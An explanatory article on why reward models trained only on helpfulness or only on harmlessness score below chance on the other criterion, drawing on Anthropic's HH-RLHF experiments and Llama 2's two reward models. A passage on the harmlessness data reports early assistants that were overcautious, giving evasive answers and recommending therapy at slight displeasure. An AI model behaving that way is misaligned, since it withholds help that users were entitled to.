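# How reward models trained only on helpfulness or only on harmlessness score on the other kind of comparison

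## Reward models, comparisons and accuracy against chance

A reward model, usually built from a language model, scores responses and is meant to give the higher score to whichever of two responses people would prefer. AI companies use these scores to train chat assistants. The model learns from comparisons, each with one prompt, two responses and a label marking which response someone preferred. The label depends on the question that person was answering, since someone who picks one response as more helpful may well pick the other as less harmful.

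Developers can train a reward model on helpfulness comparisons alone (a helpful-only model), on harmlessness comparisons alone (a harmless-only model) or on both (a mixed model). A model that had learned nothing about harm would be right on about half of harmlessness comparisons, but some helpful-only models score far below that. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported accuracy "much worse than chance" both for helpful-only models on harmlessness comparisons and for harmless-only models on helpfulness comparisons. They took this as evidence that the two goals conflict. The strength of that evidence depends on what such a score measures.

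### Where the comparisons come from

Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a language model and, at each turn, picked one of two candidate responses. In the helpfulness task, they asked for advice or help with some piece of work and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, they wrote red-team prompts, which are meant to elicit harmful responses, and chose the more *harmful* response, so the response they passed over is labeled as the preferred one. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It has since published both datasets under the name HH-RLHF.

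A reward model trained on these data receives the prompt and the responses, but not the question the worker was answering. That question is an example of what *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls hidden context, which is information that affects the label but is not given to the model. A helpful-only model scores a harmlessness comparison as it would any other, because the input doesn't show that the criterion has changed.

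### From comparisons to scores

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give the standard construction. A language model converts a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a long list of numbers, the hidden representation $h_{x,y}$, from which it would ordinarily predict the next word. A reward model replaces that last step with a linear head, a second list of numbers $u$ that works as a set of weights:

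$$r(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$$

The angle brackets mean "multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products". The result, $r(x,y)$, is a single number called the score.

Training needs some link between scores and people's choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from the assumption that each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If we write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the item's score, the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ becomes

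$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\succ$ stands for "is preferred to" and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. This is a model of noisy choice. People are inconsistent, and the closer two responses are in quality, the nearer the choice comes to a coin toss.

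The training loss is the average surprise of the labels under that formula:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in D} -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the training set, $|D|$ the number of comparisons in it, $y^+$ the response that the label marks as preferred, $y^-$ the other one, and $\ln$ the natural logarithm. A pair adds about 0.13 to the sum if the preferred response scores two points higher than the other and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower, so confident mistakes raise the average most. Training adjusts the head and the language model beneath it to lower the average.

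*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Only differences enter the loss, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and a score of 3 does not by itself mean that a response is good. This is why researchers judge a reward model mainly by how it ranks pairs it has not seen. (The size of a lead does carry some meaning on familiar ground. Bai and colleagues found that their models trained only on helpfulness data ranked pairs correctly about as often as the sigmoid of the score difference predicted. That gives no such assurance for a different criterion.)

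The scores then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The assistant in training, which the literature calls the policy, writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Anthropic's version used the reward

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{PM}} - \lambda_{\text{KL}}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{policy}_0)$$

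in which $r_{\text{PM}}$ is the reward model's score (PM is for "preference model", Anthropic's name for a reward model) and $\text{policy}_0$ is the assistant as it was before this stage. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from that starting point, and $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ sets the price of moving. Anthropic set it at 0.001, low enough that the score did almost all of the steering. Whatever the reward model prefers, the assistant learns to produce, including on prompts where the preference is a bad one. In Anthropic's tests, red-teamers had a far easier time with assistants trained purely for helpfulness.

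### Counting agreement

Accuracy is the share of test comparisons that a model ranks as labelled. Razin and colleagues define it, for a test set $S$ of comparisons kept out of training, as

$$\mathrm{acc}_S(r) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in S} \Big( \mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y^+) > r(x,y^-)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y^+) = r(x,y^-)\big] \Big)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A pair ranked as labelled counts one, a tie counts a half, and a pair ranked the other way counts nothing. A lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 10, so accuracy shows how often a model departs from the labels but not how confidently.

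The criterion enters this formula only through the labels in $S$, so the same model can have quite different accuracies on two test sets. Own accuracy is a model's accuracy on a test set labelled by the criterion it was trained on, and cross-accuracy is its accuracy on a test set labelled by the other criterion. For instance, a harmless-only model's accuracy on helpfulness comparisons is a cross-accuracy.

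A reward model's accuracy should be compared with chance, the accuracy of random guessing. Chance is 50% when the model chooses between two responses. In some newer tests the model picks the best of several responses, and with four responses chance is 25%. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) uses both kinds of test on helpful-only, harmless-only and mixed models. In such a study, an accuracy of 34% would be well below chance on pairs but well above it on sets of four.

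Random guessing on 1,000 pairs has an expected accuracy of 50%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. A score of 48% would therefore be consistent with guessing, but a score of 34% would be about ten standard errors below chance, too far to be explained by luck.

### One request, two labels

Suppose a user writes that a neighbour is away for the week and asks how to get in through the neighbour's back door without a key. Response A gives clear instructions for opening a simple lock. Response B politely refuses and suggests ringing the neighbour. This is a refusal pair, a comparison in which one response complies with the request and the other declines it.

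A worker choosing the more helpful response would probably take A, since it does what the user asked. A worker judging harm would mark A as more harmful, which makes B the preferred response in the harmlessness data. If a helpful-only model scores A at 1.5 and B at −0.7, the difference of 2.2 points corresponds to a 90% probability that people prefer A. That ranking counts as correct if the pair is in a helpfulness test set, but as an error if it is in a harmlessness test set.

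The example is invented, but published work describes the same pattern. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, gives the case of a request for bomb-making instructions, where a refusal is harmless but not helpful. When Tanwar and Atanasova tested their trained models on a request about an email that might involve a breach of privacy, the harmless-only model scored the refusal higher and the helpful-only model scored the informative answer higher.

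The two labels do not always conflict, however. If both responses to the neighbour question were refusals, one curt and one kind, many people would pick the kind one on either criterion. (*RMB* gives the higher score to the response with more guidance when two responses are equally harmless.) Cross-accuracy therefore depends heavily on which pairs are in the test set. Anthropic also collected the two sets in HH-RLHF separately, so the workers who judged red-team conversations for harm did not also judge them for helpfulness. It is reasonable to infer from such data that a helpfulness worker would have preferred A, but the data do not record that preference.

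### What a score below 50% contains

If a helpful-only model has 34% accuracy on harmlessness comparisons, multiplying all its scores by −1 gives a model with 66% accuracy. The sign change reverses the ranking of every untied pair, so correct rankings become incorrect and vice versa. Ties stay ties and still count as half. An accuracy of $a$ therefore becomes exactly $1-a$.

A minus sign cannot add any knowledge. Whatever allows the reversed model to reach 66% was already present in the original scores, so the original model had learned something that bears on the harmlessness labels, and the test set called for it with the opposite sign. (The trick works only for pairs. In a best-of-four test, reversing the scores selects the response that used to come last, and the original accuracy does not determine how often that response is the right one.)

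Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model only on harmlessness comparisons, and it scored 49.5% on helpfulness comparisons, which is about chance. Reversing its choices would give 50.5%, so the model is useless for predicting which of two responses people found more helpful, whether or not its choices are reversed.

One might expect the same of a helpful-only model on harmlessness comparisons. Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-Large*, a public model trained on Reddit preferences and the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, is 73.1% accurate on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. Its makers warn that it predicts which response people will find more helpful, "not which response is less harmful", and that it should not be used to detect toxicity. If its cross-accuracy were far below 50%, ignoring that warning would be worse than choosing at random, because the higher-scoring response would usually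 be the more harmful one.

The model may not have learned anything about harm, though. A rule that gives a lower score to anything resembling a refusal would disagree with the label on the neighbour example and on every other pair where the harmlessness label favours the refusal, even though the rule includes no information about what a burglary is. The model also need not disagree with the labels on every kind of pair. Suppose 60 of every 100 comparisons in a harmlessness test set are these refusal pairs. If a helpful-only model ranks 20% of the refusal pairs and 55% of the rest as labelled, it gets 12 and 22 right, or 34% overall, even though it does slightly better than chance on the 40 other comparisons. Good performance on some pairs can also cancel bad performance on others and produce a score near 50%, so even the 49.5% model may have learned something that the average doesn't show.

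Own accuracy on data of this kind is usually only around 65–75% because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, "two reasonable annotators may disagree," and a model cannot reliably predict a label that a second careful person would not have given. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. For *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two of its authors independently judged 200 pairs of responses to HH-RLHF prompts and agreed on 78%. Disagreement also limits how low a score can go. If no scoring rule can match more than 75% of the labels in a test set, then none can match fewer than 25%, because reversing such a rule would match more than 75%. On that test set, a cross-accuracy of 34% is nearly two thirds of the way from guessing (50%) to the lowest possible score.

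## Anthropic's 2022 experiment with mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data

The "much worse than chance" result comes from a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained reward models on varying proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Others have since reused the data, including Tanwar and Atanasova, who used 54 reward models of their own. Most later work on the question still starts from the 2022 experiment, but how much we can conclude from it depends on some details of the data.

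### How the two datasets differ

Workers answered different questions for the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and the two datasets also came from somewhat different people. Anthropic sent its high-priority tasks to about 30 "select" workers, many of them picked for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. A second group came from the general pool of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They worked less regularly and mostly did red-teaming. Anthropic did not screen workers by how often their labels agreed with anyone else's.

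A conversation typically gave about four comparisons. At each turn, the worker wrote a message, saw two responses, and chose one to continue from. Workers in the helpfulness task chose the better response, so their conversations tended to improve, while red-teamers chose the more harmful one, so theirs tended to get worse. By the third or fourth turn of a red-team conversation, the assistant may have already gone along with something bad before the two responses being compared. The interface also recorded how strongly the worker preferred the chosen response. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

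To collect harmlessness data, Anthropic asked red-teamers to pick the worse response. It wanted them to be free to trick the models as thoroughly as they could, which was useful for its other work on harmful outputs. Early versions of the task asked workers to choose the least harmful response, but they sometimes found this confusing while trying to provoke harm, and the confusion often led to errors in the data.

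The written instructions also made the two criteria overlap. Workers on the helpfulness task read that the assistant should never condone "obviously bad or illegal behavior" and should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. A later message to the select workers suggested that they try some "sensitive/bad-seeming tasks" in the helpfulness task, and that they count factual errors as harmful when red-teaming. A helpful-only model was therefore probably trained on some comparisons in which the refusal won, and a harmless-only model on some in which the more accurate answer won. Both kinds of comparison should raise cross-accuracy, so they can't explain why it fell below chance.

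The first batch, the base set, has 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Its responses all came from a language model with 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had trained to imitate a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. A second batch added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 harmlessness ones. For this batch, the system wrote several candidates for each response, usually 16, and showed workers the one that an earlier reward model scored highest. The mixture experiment used these two batches together, so the helpfulness data had more of the better-written responses. A third batch of 22,000 comparisons, all for helpfulness, came from assistants that Anthropic was still improving.

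How good are the labels? The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers comes from about 320 test comparisons, and Bai and colleagues call it poor next to similar projects. (They suspect that the sample was an unlucky one, since their reward models also did several points worse on it than on the full test set.) Suppose that each comparison has a right answer, and that researchers and workers find it independently with the same probability $q$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

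$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.63,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.75$. On these assumptions, 63% agreement means that each side is right about three times in four. If the two sides share some of their mistakes, $q$ is lower.

The workers' labels were partly predictable, despite their low agreement with researchers. The reward models matched these labels more often than the researchers did, and the final model, trained on all three batches, matched them on 74% of the base test set. Reversing its scores would give 26% accuracy, so a model can score well below 50% on these data despite the label noise.

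### Eleven mixtures at seven sizes

Bai and colleagues used language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. They trained them on eleven mixtures of data, ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Every mixture contained 42,000 comparisons, because that was how many harmlessness comparisons they had. If the total had varied, a model trained on one kind of data might have done badly just because it had seen fewer examples.

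The models at the two ends were helpful-only or harmless-only just in their last stage of training. Anthropic had first trained each one on comparisons made from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, a stage it calls preference model pretraining. StackExchange users mostly vote for useful answers, so the harmless-only models probably started with some preference for useful answers, which training on the red-team data had to overcome.

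Reward models trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data had accuracy "far below random chance levels" on the other test set. The paper shows these accuracies only as curves and gives no numbers for them in its text, so it is hard to say how far below chance they were.

One can at least estimate the own accuracy of the helpful-only models. For reward models trained and tested on helpfulness data, the paper fits a formula that amounts to

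$$a \approx 0.72 + 0.015\,\log\frac{n}{80{,}000} + 0.007\,\log\frac{N}{100\text{ billion}}$$

where $a$ is the accuracy, $n$ the number of training comparisons and $N$ the number of parameters. With 52 billion parameters and 42,000 comparisons this comes to about 71%. For the smallest model it comes to about 65% if the logarithm is natural and 69% if it is to base 10 (the paper doesn't specify which, and for the largest model it hardly matters). So the helpful-only models were only moderately good at their own task. There is no such formula for harmlessness, where the trends were less regular, or for cross-accuracy.

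For mixtures of the two kinds of data, Bai and colleagues plot the average of a model's accuracy on the two test sets. For large models, this average rises steeply as soon as the training data include a little of the second kind, then stays fairly flat across the middle of the range. For small models, it rises more gradually to a distinct peak near the middle, so the proportions matter more. The largest models could thus recover a good deal of accuracy from the first few thousand comparisons of the missing kind. That is not many examples from which to learn what is harmful in general, so a plausible guess is that the large models had already learned much of this in their original training on text, and that the examples mainly taught them when to use it.

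### More weight on harmlessness

A second experiment kept all the comparisons and changed how much the harmlessness ones counted. The training loss became

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmlessness}}$$

with $\lambda$ set to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10. The reason for trying this was that the data had more than twice as many helpfulness comparisons as harmlessness ones. If each term adds up the losses of all its comparisons, harmlessness has about 31% of the total weight at $\lambda = 1$, 48% at $\lambda = 2$, 58% at $\lambda = 3$ and 82% at $\lambda = 10$. Average accuracy over the two test sets was higher at 2 or 3 than at 1, which is what one would expect if a rough balance works best.

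Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest. (These are presumably percentage points, as the paper describes the same figures once as a fall in accuracy and once as a rise in the error rate.) Harmlessness could therefore have about four fifths of the weight in the largest model's training with very little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. In the mixture experiment, by contrast, models of that size scored far below chance on one criterion when trained only on data for the other. Large models can apparently do quite well on a criterion that has less weight in training, as long as the training includes some data for it.

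Bai and colleagues also tried adding a different skill, summarisation. They took an existing set of comparisons between summaries and rewrote each as a chat in which a user asks for a summary of an article. They then trained reward models on the summary comparisons alone, on the helpfulness and harmlessness data alone, and on all the data. Large models trained on all the data did as well on each kind of test as models trained only on that kind of data. They conclude that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is "relatively unique".

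That comparison rules out the explanation that any two kinds of data interfere with each other inside a single reward model. It is weaker evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness are a special case, because the paper makes its claim about summaries for large models, which also lose little when they learn helpfulness and harmlessness together. The striking failures came from models trained on only one kind of data. The relevant comparison for those is how well a model trained only on chat comparisons ranks summaries. If it scores near 50% or above, the scores far below 50% on harmlessness need a separate explanation. The paper's discussion of summaries covers only the effect of mixing.

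### Opposed goals or different prompts

The paper offers two interpretations of these results. The first is that harmlessness often limits how helpful a response can be, so the two are "partially anti-correlated objectives", meaning that a response that does better on one tends to do worse on the other. This interpretation became the more popular one. The benchmark *RMB*, for example, cites the paper for an "intrinsic conflict between the two objectives", which is stronger wording than the paper's own.

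The second reading is a conjecture about how the mixed models work. They may first classify the prompt as an ordinary request or a red-team prompt, and then score the responses by whichever standard fits. One simple way to write this down (the formula is only an illustration, and isn't in the paper) is

$$r(x,y) = \big(1-p(x)\big)\,r_{\text{help}}(x,y) + p(x)\,r_{\text{harm}}(x,y)$$

where $p(x)$ is the model's estimate of the probability that prompt $x$ comes from the red-team data, and $r_{\text{help}}$ and $r_{\text{harm}}$ are the scores that the two standards would give.

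Suppose that, for the question about the neighbour's back door, the helpfulness standard puts the lock-picking instructions 2.2 points ahead of the refusal, and the harmlessness standard puts the refusal ahead by the same amount. If $p(x) = 0.9$, the refusal wins by $0.9 \times 2.2 - 0.1 \times 2.2 = 1.76$ points. For a question about soup, $p(x)$ would be close to zero and the harmlessness standard would hardly affect the score. A model like this can apply opposite standards and still do well on both test sets, because it rarely has to apply both to the same prompt. Blending the standards also shrinks the lead from 2.2 points to 1.76, which would fit the paper's finding that reward models trained on the mixture are slightly underconfident.

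This only works if the prompts show which dataset they came from, and they do. In a separate experiment, Bai and colleagues tried to detect red-team prompts using only helpfulness prompts as a reference. They recorded a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) for each prompt and measured how far these were from the average for helpfulness prompts, allowing for the usual variation. In the best case, a random red-team prompt was farther from this average than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After the detector had seen ten red-team prompts, this rose to 94% with the largest model and 86% with the smallest. The two datasets also cover different topics. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) sorted the two halves of HH-RLHF by topic in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, and the only topic they found in both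 was the generic back-and-forth between user and assistant.

The conjecture would also explain why size helps. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, so they need fewer compromises between the two standards and the exact mixture affects them less.

The data must contain some separation of this kind or a good deal of agreement between the criteria. If the two test sets contained the same prompts and responses with every label reversed, each pair that a model got right on one test would be an error on the other. Its two accuracies would then average 50%, whatever its size or training mixture. But the final reward model was right on 74% of the base test set, which is split almost evenly between helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. That is far above the roughly 50% expected if the criteria always disagreed and the prompts were indistinguishable.

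This weakens the first reading as a claim about values. The helpful-only model learned from people asking for recipes, advice and help with documents, where the response that does what the user asked usually wins. Nobody labelled the red-team conversations for helpfulness, so the model is extrapolating when it ranks those responses. A British driver who has never been abroad, asked which side of the road to drive on in France, will do worse than chance because the rule the driver learned is wrong there, even though British and French traffic laws have the same purpose. A cross-accuracy below 50% shows that a rule learned from one set of prompts tends to give the wrong answer on another set, not that people who judged the same responses on both criteria would rank them in opposite orders.

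The scores also give some evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness really conflict. Each model scored well below 50% on the other kind of comparison, whereas confusion from unfamiliar prompts alone should have moved its accuracy towards 50%. Some features must therefore make a response more likely to be preferred in one dataset and less likely in the other. Compliance and refusal are the obvious candidates. If helpfulness workers would prefer a response that gives burglary tips to one that refuses, then the helpful-only model extrapolated correctly and the conflict is real. Their instructions suggest they wouldn't prefer compliance with the worst requests, but red-team prompts ranged from violent crime to mild rudeness, and for many of them it isn't obvious which response the workers would prefer.

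Anthropic's follow-up from December 2022 comes closer to a direct test. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave red-team prompts to an assistant trained only for helpfulness, then had it repeatedly criticise and rewrite its own responses to remove anything harmful. They scored every version with three 52-billion-parameter reward models. The harmless-only and mixed models gave higher scores with each revision, while the helpful-only model's scores fell. Because the prompts stayed the same and only the responses changed, this shows the helpfulness and harmlessness scores moving in opposite directions on the same material.

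This is good evidence that the two *models* score responses in opposing ways. Curt refusals can't be the only reason, because the rewritten responses were rarely evasive. The rewrites did still withhold what the user wanted. In the paper's example, the first response to a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi recommends an app, and the revision explains that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The helpful-only model may have scored the revisions lower simply because they no longer gave the help requested. The experiment didn't measure whether a person asked to pick the more helpful response would also rate the revisions lower.

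### Learning what to avoid

Bai and colleagues had their own doubts about the harmlessness data. In a red-team comparison, the preferred response only has to be less harmful than one alternative. They write that a model can probably score very well on such prompts by answering with something like "I can't answer that", so it mostly needs to learn to recognise harmful requests, while helpfulness takes more skill. Some of their earlier assistants were too cautious and recommended therapy or professional help to users who had expressed any displeasure at all.

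As Anthropic's researchers trained a 52-billion-parameter assistant, they tracked how the reward model scored its responses to each kind of prompt. Scores on red-team prompts moved into the upper tail of the scores in the harmlessness data, while scores on helpfulness prompts stayed within the ordinary range. The assistant was over-trained on harmlessness and, in the researchers' view, probably under-trained on helpfulness. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly solved the problem.

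More red-team data of the same kind would not have helped much. If a flat refusal is the least harmful response, a model can learn it quickly, and then there is no better response for it to learn. The researchers wanted an assistant that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". But red-teamers always continued the conversation from the worse response, so beyond the first turn the data contained few good examples of how to handle a harmful request. The paper says the dataset "only tells models what *not* to do". The researchers advised others to let workers choose the better response in red-team conversations too, and planned to do so themselves.

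If the harmlessness labels often favour responses that say little, a harmless-only model can learn to score such responses highly, and it will then be wrong on most helpfulness comparisons where the fuller answer won. With data in which a thoughtful explanation beats a bare refusal, the model would learn to reward detail and engagement, which helpfulness workers also tend to like. Its accuracy on helpfulness comparisons would probably be higher, perhaps much higher. At least part of the harmless-only models' below-chance accuracy may therefore come from how Anthropic collected the data. The researchers similarly attribute the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness in their assistants partly to the collection process, but they also write that they expect the tension to be real and that caution may reduce performance somewhat.

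By the end of the year, Bai and colleagues had changed the process. They write in *Constitutional AI* that the earlier assistant gave evasive responses because crowdworkers had rewarded them. For new tests, they told workers to prefer the more thoughtful of two equally harmless responses. The harmlessness gap between assistants trained only for helpfulness and those trained for both goals was much smaller than in the first paper. They believe the new instruction was the reason, though they had also switched to a different pool of workers. They then replaced human harmlessness labels with those of a language model, which chose the less harmful response according to 16 written principles. In the new tests, assistants trained with these labels were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than those trained on the crowdworkers' labels, and they were almost never evasive.

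## Llama 2's two reward models and the public models tested beside them

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the chat models that Meta released that year. It cites Bai and colleagues at Anthropic for the observation that helpfulness and safety sometimes trade off. Meta's researchers thought this could make it hard for one reward model to do well on both, so they trained two, a Helpfulness model and a Safety model.

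Anthropic had plotted its results as curves, while Meta published accuracy figures and also ran some public reward models on the same test sets. SteamSHP-XL, one of the public models, ranked only 34.2% of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons as labelled, compared with 71.0% for Meta's Helpfulness model. The models' different training data explains the apparent contradiction between these figures.

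### Two mixtures of training data

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, saw two responses from different versions of the assistant, chose one, and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). Helpfulness and safety were separate tasks, each with its own written guidelines for choosing. Safety is roughly what Anthropic calls harmlessness, and the safety annotators concentrated on adversarial prompts, similar to red-team prompts. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons over 14 batches.

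Meta trained the Helpfulness model on all of its helpfulness comparisons, plus an equal part drawn from its safety comparisons and from public datasets. This description is loosely worded, but it probably means that half of the data were Meta's helpfulness comparisons and perhaps a quarter were its safety comparisons. The public datasets included both halves of HH-RLHF, along with forum answers and summaries. Meta trained the Safety model on all of its own safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, with about 10% helpfulness data mixed in.

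Llama 2's Helpfulness and Safety reward models were both trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data, in different proportions, although their names suggest a helpful-only and a harmless-only model and people often cite them that way. Meta chose the proportions after extensive experiments, and the 10% of helpfulness data in the Safety model's mix proved especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe. Touvron and colleagues don't report how the Safety model would have scored without that data, so their results include no harmless-only model.

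Both reward models began as copies of Meta's chat model, so that they would have the same knowledge as the chat model. Meta's examples for training the chat model included refusals, such as politely declining to insult the user with brutal, sweary jokes. The Helpfulness model had therefore probably learned something about which requests an assistant turns down before it was trained on any comparisons.

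When it came to training the assistant, Meta switched between the two scores:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{safe}}(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ has a safety tag or } r_{\text{safe}}(x,y) < 0.15 \\ r_{\text{help}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_{\text{safe}}$ and $r_{\text{help}}$ are the two models' scores, mapped to the range from 0 to 1. Meta had tagged the prompts that might draw out unsafe responses, and used the threshold of 0.15 to catch unsafe responses to other prompts. On the safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe responses scored above it. Meta's rule for choosing between the scores is similar to the switch that Bai and colleagues suspected their mixed models had learned. Meta applied the rule outside the reward models, so neither model had to determine which standard applied to a prompt.

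### Above chance on every test set

Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing and also used Anthropic's data. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model ranked in the same order as the label.

| Test comparisons | Safety model | Helpfulness model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, safety | 64.5 | 62.8 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 74.7 | 71.0 | 3.7 |
| Meta, helpfulness | 56.2 | 63.2 | 7.0 |
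| Anthropic, helpfulness | 55.4 | 72.0 | 16.6 |

Each model scores higher than the other on its own criterion, but all eight figures are above 50%. The Helpfulness model ranks safety comparisons nearly as well as the Safety model does, while the Safety model is only a little better than guessing on helpfulness comparisons.

This is roughly what one would expect from the training mixtures, since the Helpfulness model was trained on a good deal of safety data and the Safety model on little helpfulness data. The Helpfulness model may also have been trained on some of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, which were among the public datasets. Its 71.0% therefore doesn't show that a model can learn about harm from helpfulness labels alone.

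The smallest gap, 1.7 points, is probably real if the held-out comparisons divide evenly between the two criteria. Each Meta test set would then have about 7,000 comparisons, and each accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. But some of the gap comes from an extra term in the Safety model's loss, which trained it to tell safe responses from unsafe ones individually as well as in pairs. Without that term, the Safety model scored 63.7%, less than one point ahead of the Helpfulness model.

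### Clear preferences and near-ties

The averages on Meta's data are low partly because many of the pairs are close calls. As the assistant improved, its two responses became harder to tell apart, and annotators chose "negligibly better" more and more often. Touvron and colleagues also break the figures down by the strength of the annotator's preference:

| Annotator's preference | Safety test: Safety model | Safety test: Helpfulness model | Helpfulness test: Safety model | Helpfulness test: Helpfulness model |
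|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3 | 89.9 | 64.6 | 80.7 |
| Better | 76.3 | 73.2 | 57.5 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 65.7 | 63.8 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3 | 54.5 | 52.2 | 54.7 |

Both gaps grow with the strength of the preference. The gap on safety grows from 0.8 points on near-ties to 4.4 on the clearest pairs, and the gap on helpfulness grows from 2.5 to 16.1. The averages therefore understate how much the models differ where the preference is strongest. On the clearest safety pairs, the Helpfulness model makes nearly twice as many mistakes as the Safety model, 10.1% compared with 5.7%.

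These figures are nonetheless evidence against the idea that the models learned opposed rules. The Helpfulness model is most accurate on the clearest safety pairs, whereas a model that systematically preferred the less safe response should be least accurate there, because the difference it gets backwards is largest. The Safety model's accuracy on helpfulness also rises with the strength of the preference, though only to 64.6%.

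Could Meta's training method have produced this pattern? The loss included a margin $m$ that was larger for stronger preferences:

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) - m\big)$$

With a margin of 1, for example, a one-point lead for the preferred response gives the same loss as a tie would without the margin. This pushes the scores of clearly different responses further apart. But Meta's Helpfulness model still ranked 79.1% of the clearest helpfulness pairs correctly without any margin, so the margin had only a small effect.

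### Safe and unsafe responses in the safety data

For each safety comparison, annotators also recorded whether the responses were safe. In 18% of the pairs, the preferred response was safe and the other was not. Both were safe in 47% and both unsafe in 35%. The Safety model's accuracy on these three groups was 94.3%, 56.9% and 59.9%. Weighting the groups by their shares gives

$$0.18 \times 94.3 + 0.47 \times 56.9 + 0.35 \times 59.9 \approx 64.7$$

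which is very close to the 64.5% that Meta reports overall, so the test set probably has about the same make-up as the full data. More than half of the Safety model's advantage over guessing comes from the 18% of pairs with one safe response.

When both responses were safe, the annotators had to choose on another basis, probably general quality. Nearly half of the "safety" test may therefore measure much the same things as a helpfulness test. That makes it easier for the Helpfulness model to score above chance, but it doesn't fully explain the score. Even if the Helpfulness model did exactly as well as the Safety model on the 82% of pairs where both responses were safe or both were unsafe, it would need to prefer the safe response in about 84% of the remaining pairs to reach 62.8%.

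A model could also get the mixed pairs badly wrong without its average accuracy falling far below chance. If the Safety model's ranking were reversed on just those pairs, its accuracy would fall only to 48.7%. A model that scores slightly below chance on this test set could therefore still strongly prefer unsafe responses.

Meta left out every pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. Touvron and colleagues explain that they believe people will also prefer safer responses. That may usually be true, but because Meta removed the exceptions, the safe response wins every remaining pair that has one safe and one unsafe response. The excluded pairs would have been the most direct evidence of a conflict between what annotators liked and what was safe, and the paper doesn't give their number. Leaving them out probably also makes the remaining labels easier to predict,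 since some of the excluded pairs must have been labeling mistakes.

### SteamSHP-XL, a model trained only for helpfulness

The lowest accuracies in Meta's results belong to Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-XL*, a public model with 3 billion parameters. It ranked 66.8% of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons as labelled, but only 34.2% of the harmlessness ones and 43.8% of Meta's safety comparisons. With its scores reversed, it would do almost as well on harmlessness (65.8%) as it does on helpfulness the right way round. (How strong a negative correlation this implies depends on further assumptions.)

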